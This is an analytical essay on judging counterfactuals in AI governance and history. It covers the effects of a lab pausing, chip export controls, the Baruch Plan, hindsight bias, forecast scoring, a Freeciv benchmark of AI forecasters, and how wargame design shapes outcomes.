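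A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the leader stop for s months, and let its closest rival be d months behind when it stops. The rival needs d months to draw level, because it can still study the leader's last release. For the remaining s − d months it has nobody to follow, and advances at a fraction r of the normal pace. At the end of the pause, the best available AI is behind where it would have been by

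delay = s − r(s − d)

When a company pauses for twelve months with a rival three months behind, the delay is three months if the rival can keep up the full pace alone (r = 1), seven and a half months if it can manage half the pace (r = 0.5), and the full twelve if it can only copy (r = 0). The usual argument that one company's restraint achieves almost nothing assumes that r = 1.

Anthropic and Google have both taken the lead from OpenAI several times, which they couldn't have done by copying alone, so r must be well above zero for them. A lower estimate of r comes from the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Since then, by Epoch AI's measurements, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without the technique have improved by 6. If OpenAI had never shown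 the technique and no rival had found it independently, r would have been about 6/14, or 0.43, and the twelve-month pause would have delayed progress by about eight months. The delay would probably have been shorter, because companies focused on reasoning models after 2024, so the 6 points understate how much other models could have improved, and somebody else might well have found the technique within a year.

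Three to eight months is therefore a reasonable range for the delay caused by a year's pause at one leading company. The model leaves out some things that would shift this range. For instance, a company that withholds its products but continues its research can release something much better when the pause ends, so the public waits and then catches up all at once. A pause might also persuade other companies to pause, or encourage them to seize the market.

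### China without the chip controls

The export controls of October 2022 raise the same questions for countries. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap hasn't obviously widened as the controls have had time to work. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier.

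The obvious test would be to compare the gap before and after October 2022, but the public index has no scores for models released before 2023. An estimate of China's progress without the controls has to take the gap of seven months and decide how much of it to blame on chips. Different assumptions lead to very different answers:

| Assumption | Chinese lag without controls | Delay caused by the controls |
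|---|---|---|
| The shortage of chips explains the whole gap | None | 7 months |
| With enough chips, Chinese companies would have kept up as well as OpenAI's American rivals | 1.5 to 3.5 months | 3.5 to 5.5 months |
| Chinese companies need seven months to learn from American ones, whatever chips they have | 7 months | None |
| The shortage pushed Chinese companies into efficient methods they would otherwise have missed | More than 7 months | Less than none |

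These figures are calculated from one observed average, and a proper estimate would need a model of how computing power turns into better AI. But the second row does show that the first depends on too strong an assumption. Google and Anthropic faced no export controls, and they still took seven to fifteen weeks to match OpenAI's leading models from the end of 2024 on. Attributing the whole seven months to chips assumes that, without the controls, Chinese companies would have caught up faster than Google did. And since American rivals needed nearly a year to match GPT-4, the longest Chinese gaps may be due more to GPT-4's lead than to chips.

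Epoch AI's figures on computing power are the best evidence that chips mattered to some extent. It estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V4-Pro model with about 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetical operations. OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, nearly seven times as many, though Epoch AI marks that figure as speculative. The two models have almost the same score, and DeepSeek's came out eight and a half months later. People who think the controls worked can argue that DeepSeek would have used seven times the computing power and built a better model if it could have bought the chips, while those who think they failed can point out that it reached GPT-5's level without them. Both may be right. Part of the saving is unrelated to the controls, because methods improve everywhere and any developer should need fewer operations to reach a given score eight months later.

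The fourth row is the hardest to assess. It assumes that DeepSeek and others wouldn't have looked for efficient methods if chips had been plentiful. American companies had far more chips but still had good reason to use them efficiently, since a company that halves the cost of training can train a larger model for the same money. So scarcity probably explains some, but not all, of China's progress in efficiency.

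Whichever row an analyst chooses, they must also make several other assumptions. One is how many restricted chips Chinese developers obtained anyway, from stockpiles, through smugglers, or by renting them abroad. Another is where additional chips would have come from. If manufacturers were already selling all they could make, more chips for Alibaba would have meant fewer for OpenAI and Google, which would have slowed the leaders and sped up the followers. A third is whether a follower can close the gap completely. A company can get very close to the leader by learning from it, but it needs its own ideas to move ahead, so China might have remained two months behind even without restrictions.

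The size of the gap between models also depends on the unit of measurement. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, and eight points behind. If models improve by 14 points a year, eight points is about seven months of progress. Both are fair readings of the same gap, but they differ by three months, about as much as the disputed effect of the controls.

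All of this concerns the score of the best model. For the military and surveillance uses the controls targeted, the number of copies of a model that a country can run may matter more than how good its best model is. The controls could have had a large effect on that number even if they had little effect on the index.

### The Baruch Plan

Attempts to control dangerous technologies long predate the chip rules. The most ambitious was the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the plan for lessons about AI and other technologies, and asked what could have made it succeed.

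A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had drafted the original scheme with the help of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment to enforce the rules. President Truman then appointed Baruch, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee and changed the plan, insisting among other things that no country should have a veto.

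Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and atomic facilities in the early stages, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium, and that the United States wanted both revealed before it decided whether to continue. The Soviet Union proposed its own plan, and by the end of 1946 the negotiations had failed. According to the forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, diplomats kept talking until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed only in 1957.

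The obvious counterfactual is a different negotiator who presents the committee's plan unchanged. Zaidi and Dafoe think that someone who knew more about the subject might have been a better choice, but that this wouldn't have been enough to secure an agreement. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each sufficient or nearly so. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the US government would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviet government. By August 1945, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Many Americans expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw no need to give it up.

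Like Schroeder on 1914, Zaidi and Dafoe then ask what would have had to be different. Their answers, which they call distant counterfactuals, are as follows:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior place in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945 and his successors are more accommodating.
- The two powers have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are equally strong in both conventional and nuclear weapons, so that a symmetrical bargain is easier to find.
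- Their leaders care much more about the long-term danger of an arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force.

Most of these are enormous changes, and some would hardly count as success. Stalin's death would have been a very small change, since he was in his mid-sixties and could have died of an illness. It is a distant counterfactual only because so much would have had to follow from it, including new leaders who wanted an agreement and could trust American inspectors. The historian Zaidi and Dafoe cite for the idea says only that Stalin's successors "might have chosen" a softer course. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that an agreement reached in 1946 might have collapsed soon afterwards, so avoiding an arms race was even less likely than agreeing on international control.

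Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they put more weight on how officials formed their beliefs than on the result. They also list many ways in which AI differs. Governments owned nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI. AI development costs less to enter, already has great economic value, and is harder to verify from outside. Once a country has a secure ability to retaliate, more nuclear weapons add little strategic value, while no similar limit is in sight for AI. Most of these differences make control harder. But the great powers now have more in common, and know more about each other, than the United States and the Soviet Union did then, which could make agreement easier.

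### Is the technology coming anyway?

A more general disagreement underlies the dispute over each of these decisions. Technological determinists believe that a technology which is possible and valuable will be built whatever anyone decides. Their strongest evidence is that different groups often arrive at the same invention at about the same time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had conversational models by 2022. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the start of the Second World War, scientists around the world knew that an atomic bomb was possible in theory, and that Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all began work on one. Determinists also argue that competition drives development, because anyone who abstains has to expect that a rival will not.

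Five countries started atomic bomb programmes independently, but the second bomb came as early as it did partly because of the first. The German and Japanese programmes didn't get far, and Britain paused its own and sent its experts to join the American one. The American bombs dropped on Japan led the Soviets to speed up their project and the British to restart theirs. Stalin had his scientists copy the American method, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translated American report on how the bomb was made. The simultaneous starts show that many people can have the same idea, but not that each country would have finished without the others.

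The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues the opposite in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He writes that history contains a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many contemporaries had thought them inevitable. He had gathered about 160 candidates, but said many still needed a good deal of analysis.

The analysis matters because a technology can fail to take hold for reasons unrelated to restraint. Electric cars, for example, may have lost to petrol cars a century ago because their batteries were poor. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case as resistance only if an actor expected to gain substantial value from pursuing a technology and gave it up out of concern about harms that wouldn't have fallen directly on that actor. Human genetic engineering is a plausible candidate.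 Anthropic's decision in 2022 would also qualify if Amodei's account of his motives is right, although it lasted only until OpenAI acted.

A collection of such cases can refute the claim that restraint never works, but it can't show how often restraint works, because nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people did build. Some of the 160 candidates will turn out to be cases of poor technology or low demand rather than restraint, and others were only delays. The restrained technologies may also have been less tempting than AI, which already earns money and which many companies in several countries can develop.

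People who claim that a technology was inevitable usually don't say by when, so almost nothing can count against the claim. Adding a date makes it an ordinary claim about contingency, which can be debated using the same arguments as the claim about ChatGPT.

Companies' joint decisions can matter a great deal, even though the determinists are right that a single company can usually do little to stop a technology that its competitors also want. If the three leading American companies had all held back, the next-best models would mostly have been some months behind, and their developers would have had nobody ahead to learn from. By the formula above, r might then have been quite low.

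Belief in inevitability also influences what companies do. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by two historians that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic released Claude is a fair example. Once he had concluded that a race had begun, he saw no further point in staying out of it. A record of such reasoning is good evidence of why a company acted but poor evidence that the race was unavoidable, because each competitor may have been reasoning the same way about the others.

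## Can a judgement about what would have happened be scored?

Amodei's estimate that Anthropic gained the world a few months by holding Claude back can never be checked against an outcome, and neither can Lebow's or Levy's verdict on 1914. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain builds up a record that anyone can compare with the weather. People who make counterfactual claims have no such record, so psychologists have had to study their judgements indirectly. More recently, researchers have used artificial worlds in which they can replay a decision and score people's or machines' predictions about it.

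### Hindsight and close calls

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. In one, people read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then gave probabilities for four endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group wasn't told how the war ended, and each of the other four was told that a different ending had happened. On average, people who weren't told the ending gave a British victory about 34%, while those told that the British won gave it about 57%. Those told that the Gurkhas won gave that ending about 38%, compared with about 21% among people who weren't told, although the Gurkhas actually lost. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still gave it too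 much probability, so they evidently didn't notice how much knowing it had swayed them.

Hindsight can distort both probabilities that make up contingency. Suppose an analyst in 2022 would have given an AI boom a 70% chance with the release of ChatGPT and 40% without it. Now that the boom has happened, she might say 95% and 80%. Her estimate of how much the release mattered has fallen from 30 percentage points to 15, though she has learned nothing about what OpenAI's rivals would have done. Guesses that people wrote down beforehand can partly correct for this. For example, the betting pool at OpenAI recorded how few users the staff expected, so an analyst doesn't have to rely on their memories.

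Political experts are also biased in favour of their own theories. In 1998 Tetlock published two studies of how specialists in world politics judge close calls, meaning claims that history nearly took a different course. In one, specialists tended to reject close calls that threatened a theory they favoured. For instance, those who trusted nuclear deterrence were less willing to believe that a Cold War crisis had almost ended in nuclear war. In the other, he went back to specialists whose forecasts had failed and found them much more open to close calls. Someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Both tendencies were stronger in people who disliked ambiguity.

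It can be reasonable to reject a claim that history nearly went differently because it conflicts with a well-supported theory. But that doesn't explain why specialists were so much more willing to believe history could have gone differently when the change would have made their own forecasts correct.

Tetlock's interest in the subject came from the Cold War. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that in 1984 neither American liberals nor conservatives expected anything like Gorbachev's reforms. Afterwards, conservatives said Reagan had won the Cold War, and liberals said the failing Soviet economy would have forced the change anyway. Tetlock points out that both claims depend on what would have happened if Carter had beaten Reagan in 1980, which nobody knows.

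Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts so that he could check them against events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) recounts that by 2005 he had gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, and had found overconfidence, hindsight bias and self-serving counterfactuals. When the experts were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% to 70% of the time, even though they knew their predictions could be checked. It would be surprising if they were more careful about counterfactuals, which can't be checked this way.

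### Spelling out the alternatives

An obvious remedy to try for hindsight bias is to have people imagine other outcomes in detail. Tetlock and Lebow tested this in a 2001 study. They asked specialists how likely it had been, at successive points in the Cuban missile crisis, that it would end more violently than it did. Some first divided the violent endings into more specific ones, such as fighting confined to Cuba and fighting that spread beyond it, and judged each separately. This introduced a different bias by raising the total probability they gave to violence. The effect was largest among specialists less attached to tidy general theories, who were also the least prone to hindsight bias.

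Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialist gives a peaceful ending 80% and all violent endings together 20%. When asked about four kinds of violent ending separately, he gives each 8%, or 32% in total. With the 80% for peace, that adds up to 112%. Either he underestimated violence at first or he overestimated it the second time, and the experiment can't establish which. Similarly, a historian who lists many detailed ways the First World War could have been avoided may be correcting her hindsight bias, or she may be overestimating how likely peace was.

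The total of 112% proves that at least one of his judgements is wrong, even though no one can observe the violent endings. Researchers can therefore score counterfactual judgements for consistency when they can't score them for truth. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026), a paper on forecasting data series under invented conditions, takes this approach. Since such conditions have no real outcomes, it proposes measuring whether a forecast fits both the earlier data and the stated condition. A consistency test can catch careless reasoning, but it can't settle a dispute between people whose views are each consistent, as could be the case if one thinks the release of ChatGPT made no difference and the other thinks it changed everything.

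### What would China experts have predicted?

Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) tried a more elaborate test of this sort in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* American experts on China blame the deterioration on various past decisions. If a decision really was a turning point, imagining it going the other way should give an expert a noticeably different view of China today, and different forecasts. Scoblic and colleagues call this a "silver standard" because there is no gold standard.

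They interviewed 15 experts and read the work of many more. They then sorted the opinions into four schools of thought, based on how aggressive each school believed China's intentions were and how strong it believed China's capabilities were. They wrote an 800-word essay and an 80-word summary for each school. Then they turned the opinions into numbers, estimating, for example, that the most hawkish school was 80% confident that China was aggressive and the least worried school 30% confident.

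The forecasts covered five possible futures:

- China lashes out militarily within ten years.
- China gains a very large technological lead over the United States.
- China's military strength equals that of the United States.
- China has unexpected economic problems.
- The two countries cooperate to their mutual benefit.

Scoblic and colleagues started with 20 forecasts, one for each pairing of the five futures with the four schools. They then imagined four different pasts, in which the United States pressed Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defences, took a harder line when China and the Philippines clashed over the Scarborough Shoal, stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, or never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. For each past, they revised every school's ratings of China's intentions and capabilities and calculated what the new ratings implied for the five futures.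 This produced 80 new forecasts to compare with the original 20.

The counterfactuals hardly changed the forecasts. In the most hawkish school, greater Taiwanese defence efforts lowered the estimated probability that China would lash out from 39% to 32%. Removing the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq lowered the estimated chance of a Chinese attempt to seize Taiwan by only three percentage points. Almost all the changes were within the margin of error of the original forecasts, and none made a likely future unlikely. Scoblic and colleagues suggest that many supposed turning points are "red herring hinges".

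Part of this stability comes from the arithmetic. Suppose the hawks think that an aggressive China has a 45% chance of lashing out and a defensive one 15%. (Both figures are invented.) With their 80% confidence that China is aggressive,

P(lashes out) = (0.80 × 0.45) + (0.20 × 0.15) = 0.39

Their confidence that China is aggressive has to drop to about 57% for the result to fall to 32%. Experts can therefore change their minds a lot about what China is like and still make much the same forecast, because an aggressive China might not attack and a defensive one might.

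The procedure may also leave out the most important effect of Taiwanese defence spending. As Scoblic and colleagues describe the calculation, a change in the past affects the forecasts only through China's intentions and capabilities. Hawks want Taiwan to arm itself mainly so that a China with the same ambitions and forces would decide against attacking. If the ratings don't capture that, the fall from 39% to 32% understates the effect. But even a policy that reliably cut the chance of a war between nuclear powers by seven percentage points would be extremely valuable.

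The larger difficulty is that Scoblic and colleagues estimated the schools' beliefs themselves, both before and after each change to the past. The 39% and the 32% are three researchers' estimates of what hawks think and what hawks would think if Taiwan had spent more. The researchers acknowledge that they may have misread the experts, since people mean very different things by words like "likely", and they recommend working more closely with supporters of each school. They also acknowledge that they may have picked the wrong events, leaving out China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, among others. Another possibility they raise is that the model is right about what the experts' beliefs imply, but the experts would reject it anyway because people are inconsistent. The study can't distinguish these explanations from the one the researchers find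 most interesting, which is that the events they changed weren't really turning points.

Even a perfect version, with the experts supplying every number, would measure only what the experts believe. It could usefully show hawks that they care more about a past decision than their own forecasts justify, but all four schools could still be wrong about what the decision did.

### How to score a probability

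Testing a judgement against the truth requires a world in which the outcome is known and a rule for comparing that outcome with the stated probability. The usual rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and they are averaged over all the questions. Someone who knows nothing can guarantee a score of 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

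Aldous (2019), a statistician, separates the expected score into two parts. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q,

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is chance, which is the same for every forecaster, and the second is the forecaster's own error. The table shows both parts for an event with a true probability of 60%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
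|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The perfect forecast has the best expected score, but its advantage over forecasts that are ten percentage points off is only 0.01. If the event happens, the forecast of 90% gets the best score even though it was far too high. It takes many questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

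Past events can supply many questions, but only about what actually happened. FutureSearch, for example, has AI systems forecast 1,907 questions whose answers are already known, using only web pages collected before each answer was known. A similar set of questions about OpenAI could test someone's estimate of how many users ChatGPT would gain after its release, but not their estimate of how many a rival's chatbot would have gained if ChatGPT had not been released.

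People who forecast well are less prone to overconfidence, so their counterfactual judgements probably deserve some extra weight. But according to *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought*, a 2024 article in *Critical Review*, a theorist's skill at forecasting is weak evidence that the theory is true. A good forecaster may rely on trends and base rates, which are much less useful for judging what would have happened under different conditions.

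### Replaying a saved game

IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, tried to solve the problem with simulations in a programme called FOCUS, which was running by 2019. Analysts who review an intelligence failure usually conclude that some other method would have prevented it, and agencies turn such conclusions into official practice. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* noted that little evidence showed these were usually the right lessons. The programme therefore had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, where the organisers could find out what a different decision would have led to.

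IARPA says FOCUS helped analysts answer such questions correctly, but its closing summary gives no figures for how accurate they were or how much they improved. Scoblic and colleagues say research on counterfactuals in simulated worlds reinforced the finding that top forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities. They give no figures either, and Tetlock had himself taken part in FOCUS. The programme shows that such a test is practical, but these statements are weak evidence that people can pass it.

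*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a more recent project, does have published scores, though mainly for AI systems. It uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations found cities, discover technologies and fight over territory. The software plays a game to turn 60 and saves it. A language model then receives a report on the state of the world and forecasts what will happen at intervals up to turn 270. The published sample report has about 300 lines of tables and events, and six maps. In the sample world, a civilisation called the Komi has 19 cities at turn 60, and one question is whether it will have more than 25 at turn 240.

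To test a counterfactual, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy, and let the software play on. They tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. The gold is a large change, since the richest civilisation in the sample world has only 455. The language model forecasts the same event twice, once from the original report and once after being told about the change. The researchers then compare both forecasts with what happened in the altered game.

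They define the intervention gain as the improvement from the first forecast to the second. A positive gain means knowing about the change brought the forecast closer to the truth in the altered game. The average gain was positive for all nine models they tested, on both changes. It ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

If these gains are differences in Brier score, they are modest but worth having. By Aldous's formula, a model that fully corrected a forecast 20 percentage points off the true probability would improve its score by 0.04 on average.

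However, a positive gain doesn't prove that a model understood what the change did. Any question beginning with "if" might make a model more cautious, which would improve its score if it had been overconfident. Lee and colleagues checked for something like this with a placebo, a condition that changed nothing. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was practically the same on the ordinary questions (0.169) and with the placebo (0.165), but it was 0.360 with the real change to a republic.

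Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that models respond to the content of a change and not just to its wording. That is fair, but the score got much worse, and 0.360 is well above the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. Opus 4.5 may have misjudged the effect of becoming a republic, or the altered games may have been harder to predict. Opus 4.5 also isn't one of the nine models with positive gains, so a better check would be to give the placebo to those nine and see whether their gains disappear.

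There is even less evidence on human forecasters. In a pilot, ten people answered 24 questions about two of the game worlds, spreading their probability over five ranges for the number of cities, the number of technologies or the amount of gold. The score extends the Brier score to quantities, and lower is again better. The individuals averaged 0.171, and their combined forecast scored 0.154. Spreading the probability evenly over the five ranges, which requires no knowledge of the game, would have scored better, at 0.152. Lee and colleagues treat the pilot only as a sign that people can do the task. It provides no evidence about people's skill at counterfactuals, because the questions concerned how the games would continue with nothing changed.

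### Scoring the difference

A forecaster can estimate both of the probabilities behind a contingency well and still get the difference between them wrong. Suppose that a civilisation has a 55% chance of surviving as a republic and a 50% chance otherwise. A forecaster who says 50% and 55% is only five points out each time, which worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0025. But she would wrongly conclude that being a republic lowers the chance of survival, and would advise the civilisation against becoming one. Intervention gain doesn't solve this problem, because it compares two forecasts with the outcome in one altered game and doesn't measure how far that game differed from the original.

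A simulation could measure contingency directly by running each version many times with different random events and counting how often the outcome occurs. Lee and colleagues propose repeated runs of this kind as a future extension, but for now each forecast is scored against a single result. If the true probabilities are 60% and 50%, a hundred runs of each version would estimate the ten-point difference with a standard error of seven points. A thousand runs of each would reduce the error to about two points. That many runs is easy for a computer game but impractical for wargames with human players, where twenty games is already a big study.

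### From Freeciv to history

There is some evidence that ordinary forecasting skill carries over from the game to the real world. Across 30 language models, rankings in Freeciv had a correlation of 0.43 with rankings on a set of real-world questions, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead, but only 0.17 for events 150 turns ahead, which could easily be chance. More capable models tend to do better on both tests, so the correlation may reflect general ability more than any skill specific to forecasting.

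No comparable figure can exist for counterfactuals about history, because calculating it would require true answers about what would have happened to compare with the scores in the game. Any argument that skill in the game carries over to history has to rely on the two tasks being similar, and they differ in several ways.

Unlike a historian, who knows how the real world turned out, the forecaster in Freeciv doesn't know how the original game turned out. Knowing the outcome gives the historian valuable information but also exposes her to hindsight bias, the best-documented error in counterfactual judgement. The Freeciv test therefore leaves this error out. Researchers could include it by showing some forecasters the whole original game before asking about the altered copy, then comparing them with others who had seen only the first 60 turns, much as Fischhoff compared his groups.

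The game also makes much of the historian's work unnecessary. The researchers choose the antecedent, and the software keeps everything else in the saved game the same. Nobody has to explain how a civilisation became a republic, or ask whether the cause would also have changed other things. Much of the argument over Gore and Iraq depended on questions like these.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They describe the two interventions as demonstrations, without enough data for a proper test. Freeciv is also a simplified world with unchanging rules and opponents that follow fixed programs, so skill at predicting them may not extend to adaptive, human-like adversaries. This matters a great deal for decisions about AI, where the main uncertainty is usually how a rival company or government would have reacted.

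The results on long-range questions are more informative because they show how hard prediction is even in a world this simple. The nine models understood the reports almost perfectly, judging by test questions about turn 60 itself. But their average Brier score rose from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, which is slightly worse than always answering 50%. All nine models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the decline in accuracy supports Levy's preference for counterfactuals that cover short periods.

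Researchers could build a more relevant simulation, with AI companies in place of civilisations, and score people's judgements about what happens when one company withholds a model. They would have to program how fast the other companies advance without a leader to copy. That is the number r from the calculation of a pause's effects, and nobody knows its value. People who think one company's restraint achieves almost nothing would get the best scores if the programmers set r close to 1, and the worst if they set it close to 0.

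## How does a wargame work, and how far does its design decide its result?

Designers of wargames with human players also make choices that can decide much of the result in advance, and most of these choices are harder to spot than the value of r in a simulation of AI companies. In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) described three RAND games about imaginary crises set in Europe in the late 1960s, and they were unusually frank about how the formats had shaped the play. They were happiest with the third game, the South Flank Exercise.

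### One game from start to finish

RAND used the exercise to research which political and military constraints leaders run into during a crisis, and what forces they would be short of. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) argue in *Wargame Pathologies*, a study of how military games go wrong, that a game's purpose should govern every other part of its design. They also warn that sponsors have some purposes in mind that no game can serve.

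The next step was a scenario in which the Soviet Union was trying to exploit a crisis involving two smaller countries. The United States was the weaker power locally, but each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage in return.

By convention, the friendly side in a wargame is Blue, the enemy is Red, and the staff who run the game are Control. Averch and Lavin gave Blue four players: a president, a secretary of state, a secretary of defense, and a chief of staff. The president and secretary of state had the final say. Red had no separate roles, which Averch and Lavin came to regret. Control played every other country.

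Players also need objectives. Blue wanted to restore the pre-crisis situation, and Red would settle for small political gains. Weuve and colleagues warn about objectives that designers leave unstated because they seem obvious. Junior officers, for example, may start a world war to win the local battle if nobody has told them to avoid one.

Nearly all information passed through Control. The two halves of Blue could confer only with a member of Control in the room, or by letters that Control screened. Notes between Blue and Red also went through Control, and neither side had ambassadors or private channels.

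The moves took two weeks, with Blue and Red meeting on alternate mornings. Each team studied and debated the situation, then wrote a plan that could combine troop movements, diplomatic notes and public statements. Control decided the plan's results, advanced the game's date and gave the other team the new situation. RAND had developed this format by trial and error. The first game had lasted only two afternoons, and each side had explained its plans in front of the other. In the second, both teams planned at the same time for a period that Control chose, but players objected that no leader would stick to a plan while news kept coming in.

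One of Control's decisions shows how much power adjudicators have. Blue had sent a note to an important third country and got no reply, while Red heard that the same country was wavering. When Red told Control that it was ready to accept Blue's terms, Control changed the third country's position so that the game could continue. Averch and Lavin defend this as legitimate, given their limited resources, but admit that it made the game less realistic. Anyone who later counted the early settlements in these crises would leave this one out, although the Red players had chosen to end it.

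After a game, the players normally explain their reasoning in a debriefing, and the staff add it to the record. During the second game, a member of Control sat with each team and wrote down its arguments, especially the minority views that lost. Weuve and colleagues quote an estimate by their co-author Stephen Downes-Martin that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and disappears unless someone collects it immediately. The figure is a rule of thumb, but without a note of Red's offer, the record of the South Flank Exercise would have shown only a crisis that kept getting worse.

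### How the format fed escalation

All three games escalated, and Averch and Lavin attributed this partly to the rules on communication. The teams could exchange only formal notes, so neither could find out what the other meant by them. Waiting looked weak, as did sending a note without a military move, so teams sent troops along with their notes. The other side took the troops as a sign that its opponent was willing to escalate.

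Red's simplest answer was to match whatever Blue did, which required no judgement about Blue's intentions. Blue began with small steps, saw Red match them, concluded that more small steps were useless and took a large one. Averch and Lavin note that the Soviet Union, by contrast, did not respond to American pressure during the Cuban missile crisis by putting pressure on Berlin.

They didn't attribute all of the escalation to the game's format. Both superpowers had committed their prestige in Europe, so a real crisis there might have escalated just as far, though probably more slowly. Still, a reader who saw only the outcomes would miss that the players escalated partly because they couldn't talk privately. A game about an AI crisis that allows the American and Chinese teams only formal notes would probably escalate for the same reason.

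### Tables, judgement and discussion

The first Prussian umpires resolved each clash with tables and dice. Wargaming spread after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870, and letting the game director decide outcomes by judgement became more popular (Hanley 2017, *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*). Designers still choose between these two methods, called rigid and free adjudication, or use a semi-rigid method, in which an umpire can overrule the tables.

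In a seminar game, a facilitator takes participants through the events of a scenario and they discuss what to do. This is cheap and often brings up problems nobody had considered, but it provides very little evidence that a plan would work, because no opponent tries to defeat it. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College suggests checking whether the report on an event covers what happened or only what people said. Wargamers call an event that produces only talk a BOGSAT, a "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Rubel complains that organisations often call these events wargames and then write that "the game demonstrated" something.

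In a matrix game, a player proposes an action, gives arguments for and against its success, and estimates the odds. An umpire or the whole group then settles on a probability, and a die roll determines whether the action succeeds. This works for political moves that no table of outcomes covers, such as persuading an ally to share its computer chips. The odds are still only the participants' opinions. In one version, everyone writes down a probability independently, they all reveal their numbers at once, and the group uses the median, which keeps the most confident speaker from setting the odds.

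Umpires who rely on judgement may rule differently if they judge the same action twice. Epstein (2026) tested this in a preprint, *Thumb on the scale*, using AI systems as umpires. He took 378 player actions from nine matrix-style games and fixed the die rolls, so that only the ruling could change an outcome. A second run changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when the umpire adjusted a number from the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it set the number itself. The games averaged 42 actions, so the higher rate amounts to about six changed outcomes per game.

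Totals can hide such changes. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight because 24 reversals went in one direction and 16 in the other. Epstein points out that consistent rulings aren't necessarily right, and human umpires may be either more or less consistent than these systems.

A rule-based game uses tables or a computer model throughout. It best suits questions about distance, supply and time, and anyone can run it again under the same rules, but each run repeats any errors in those rules. Rubel recalls a game for war college students in which the officers commanding Blue's aircraft kept complaining about their results. The staff eventually found that the computer model treated those aircraft as only 25% effective at night, a figure that predated night-vision goggles. Players can also learn the program instead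 of the subject. One naval officer kept his radars off until the computer switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns, because he knew the change meant that missiles were on the way.

An experimental game can take any of these forms, but researchers run it many times and change one factor in some of the runs. It is the only kind of game designed for internal validity.

### Why one Cold War Game went nuclear

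Design may also explain why the Cold War Game repeatedly ended in nuclear war when RAND's mathematicians ran it in the 1950s, but never did in the version run by RAND's social scientists. In the mathematicians' version, the players jointly managed 19 countries with simple economies and moved pegs on boards that everyone could see. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union attacked each other early with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied both.

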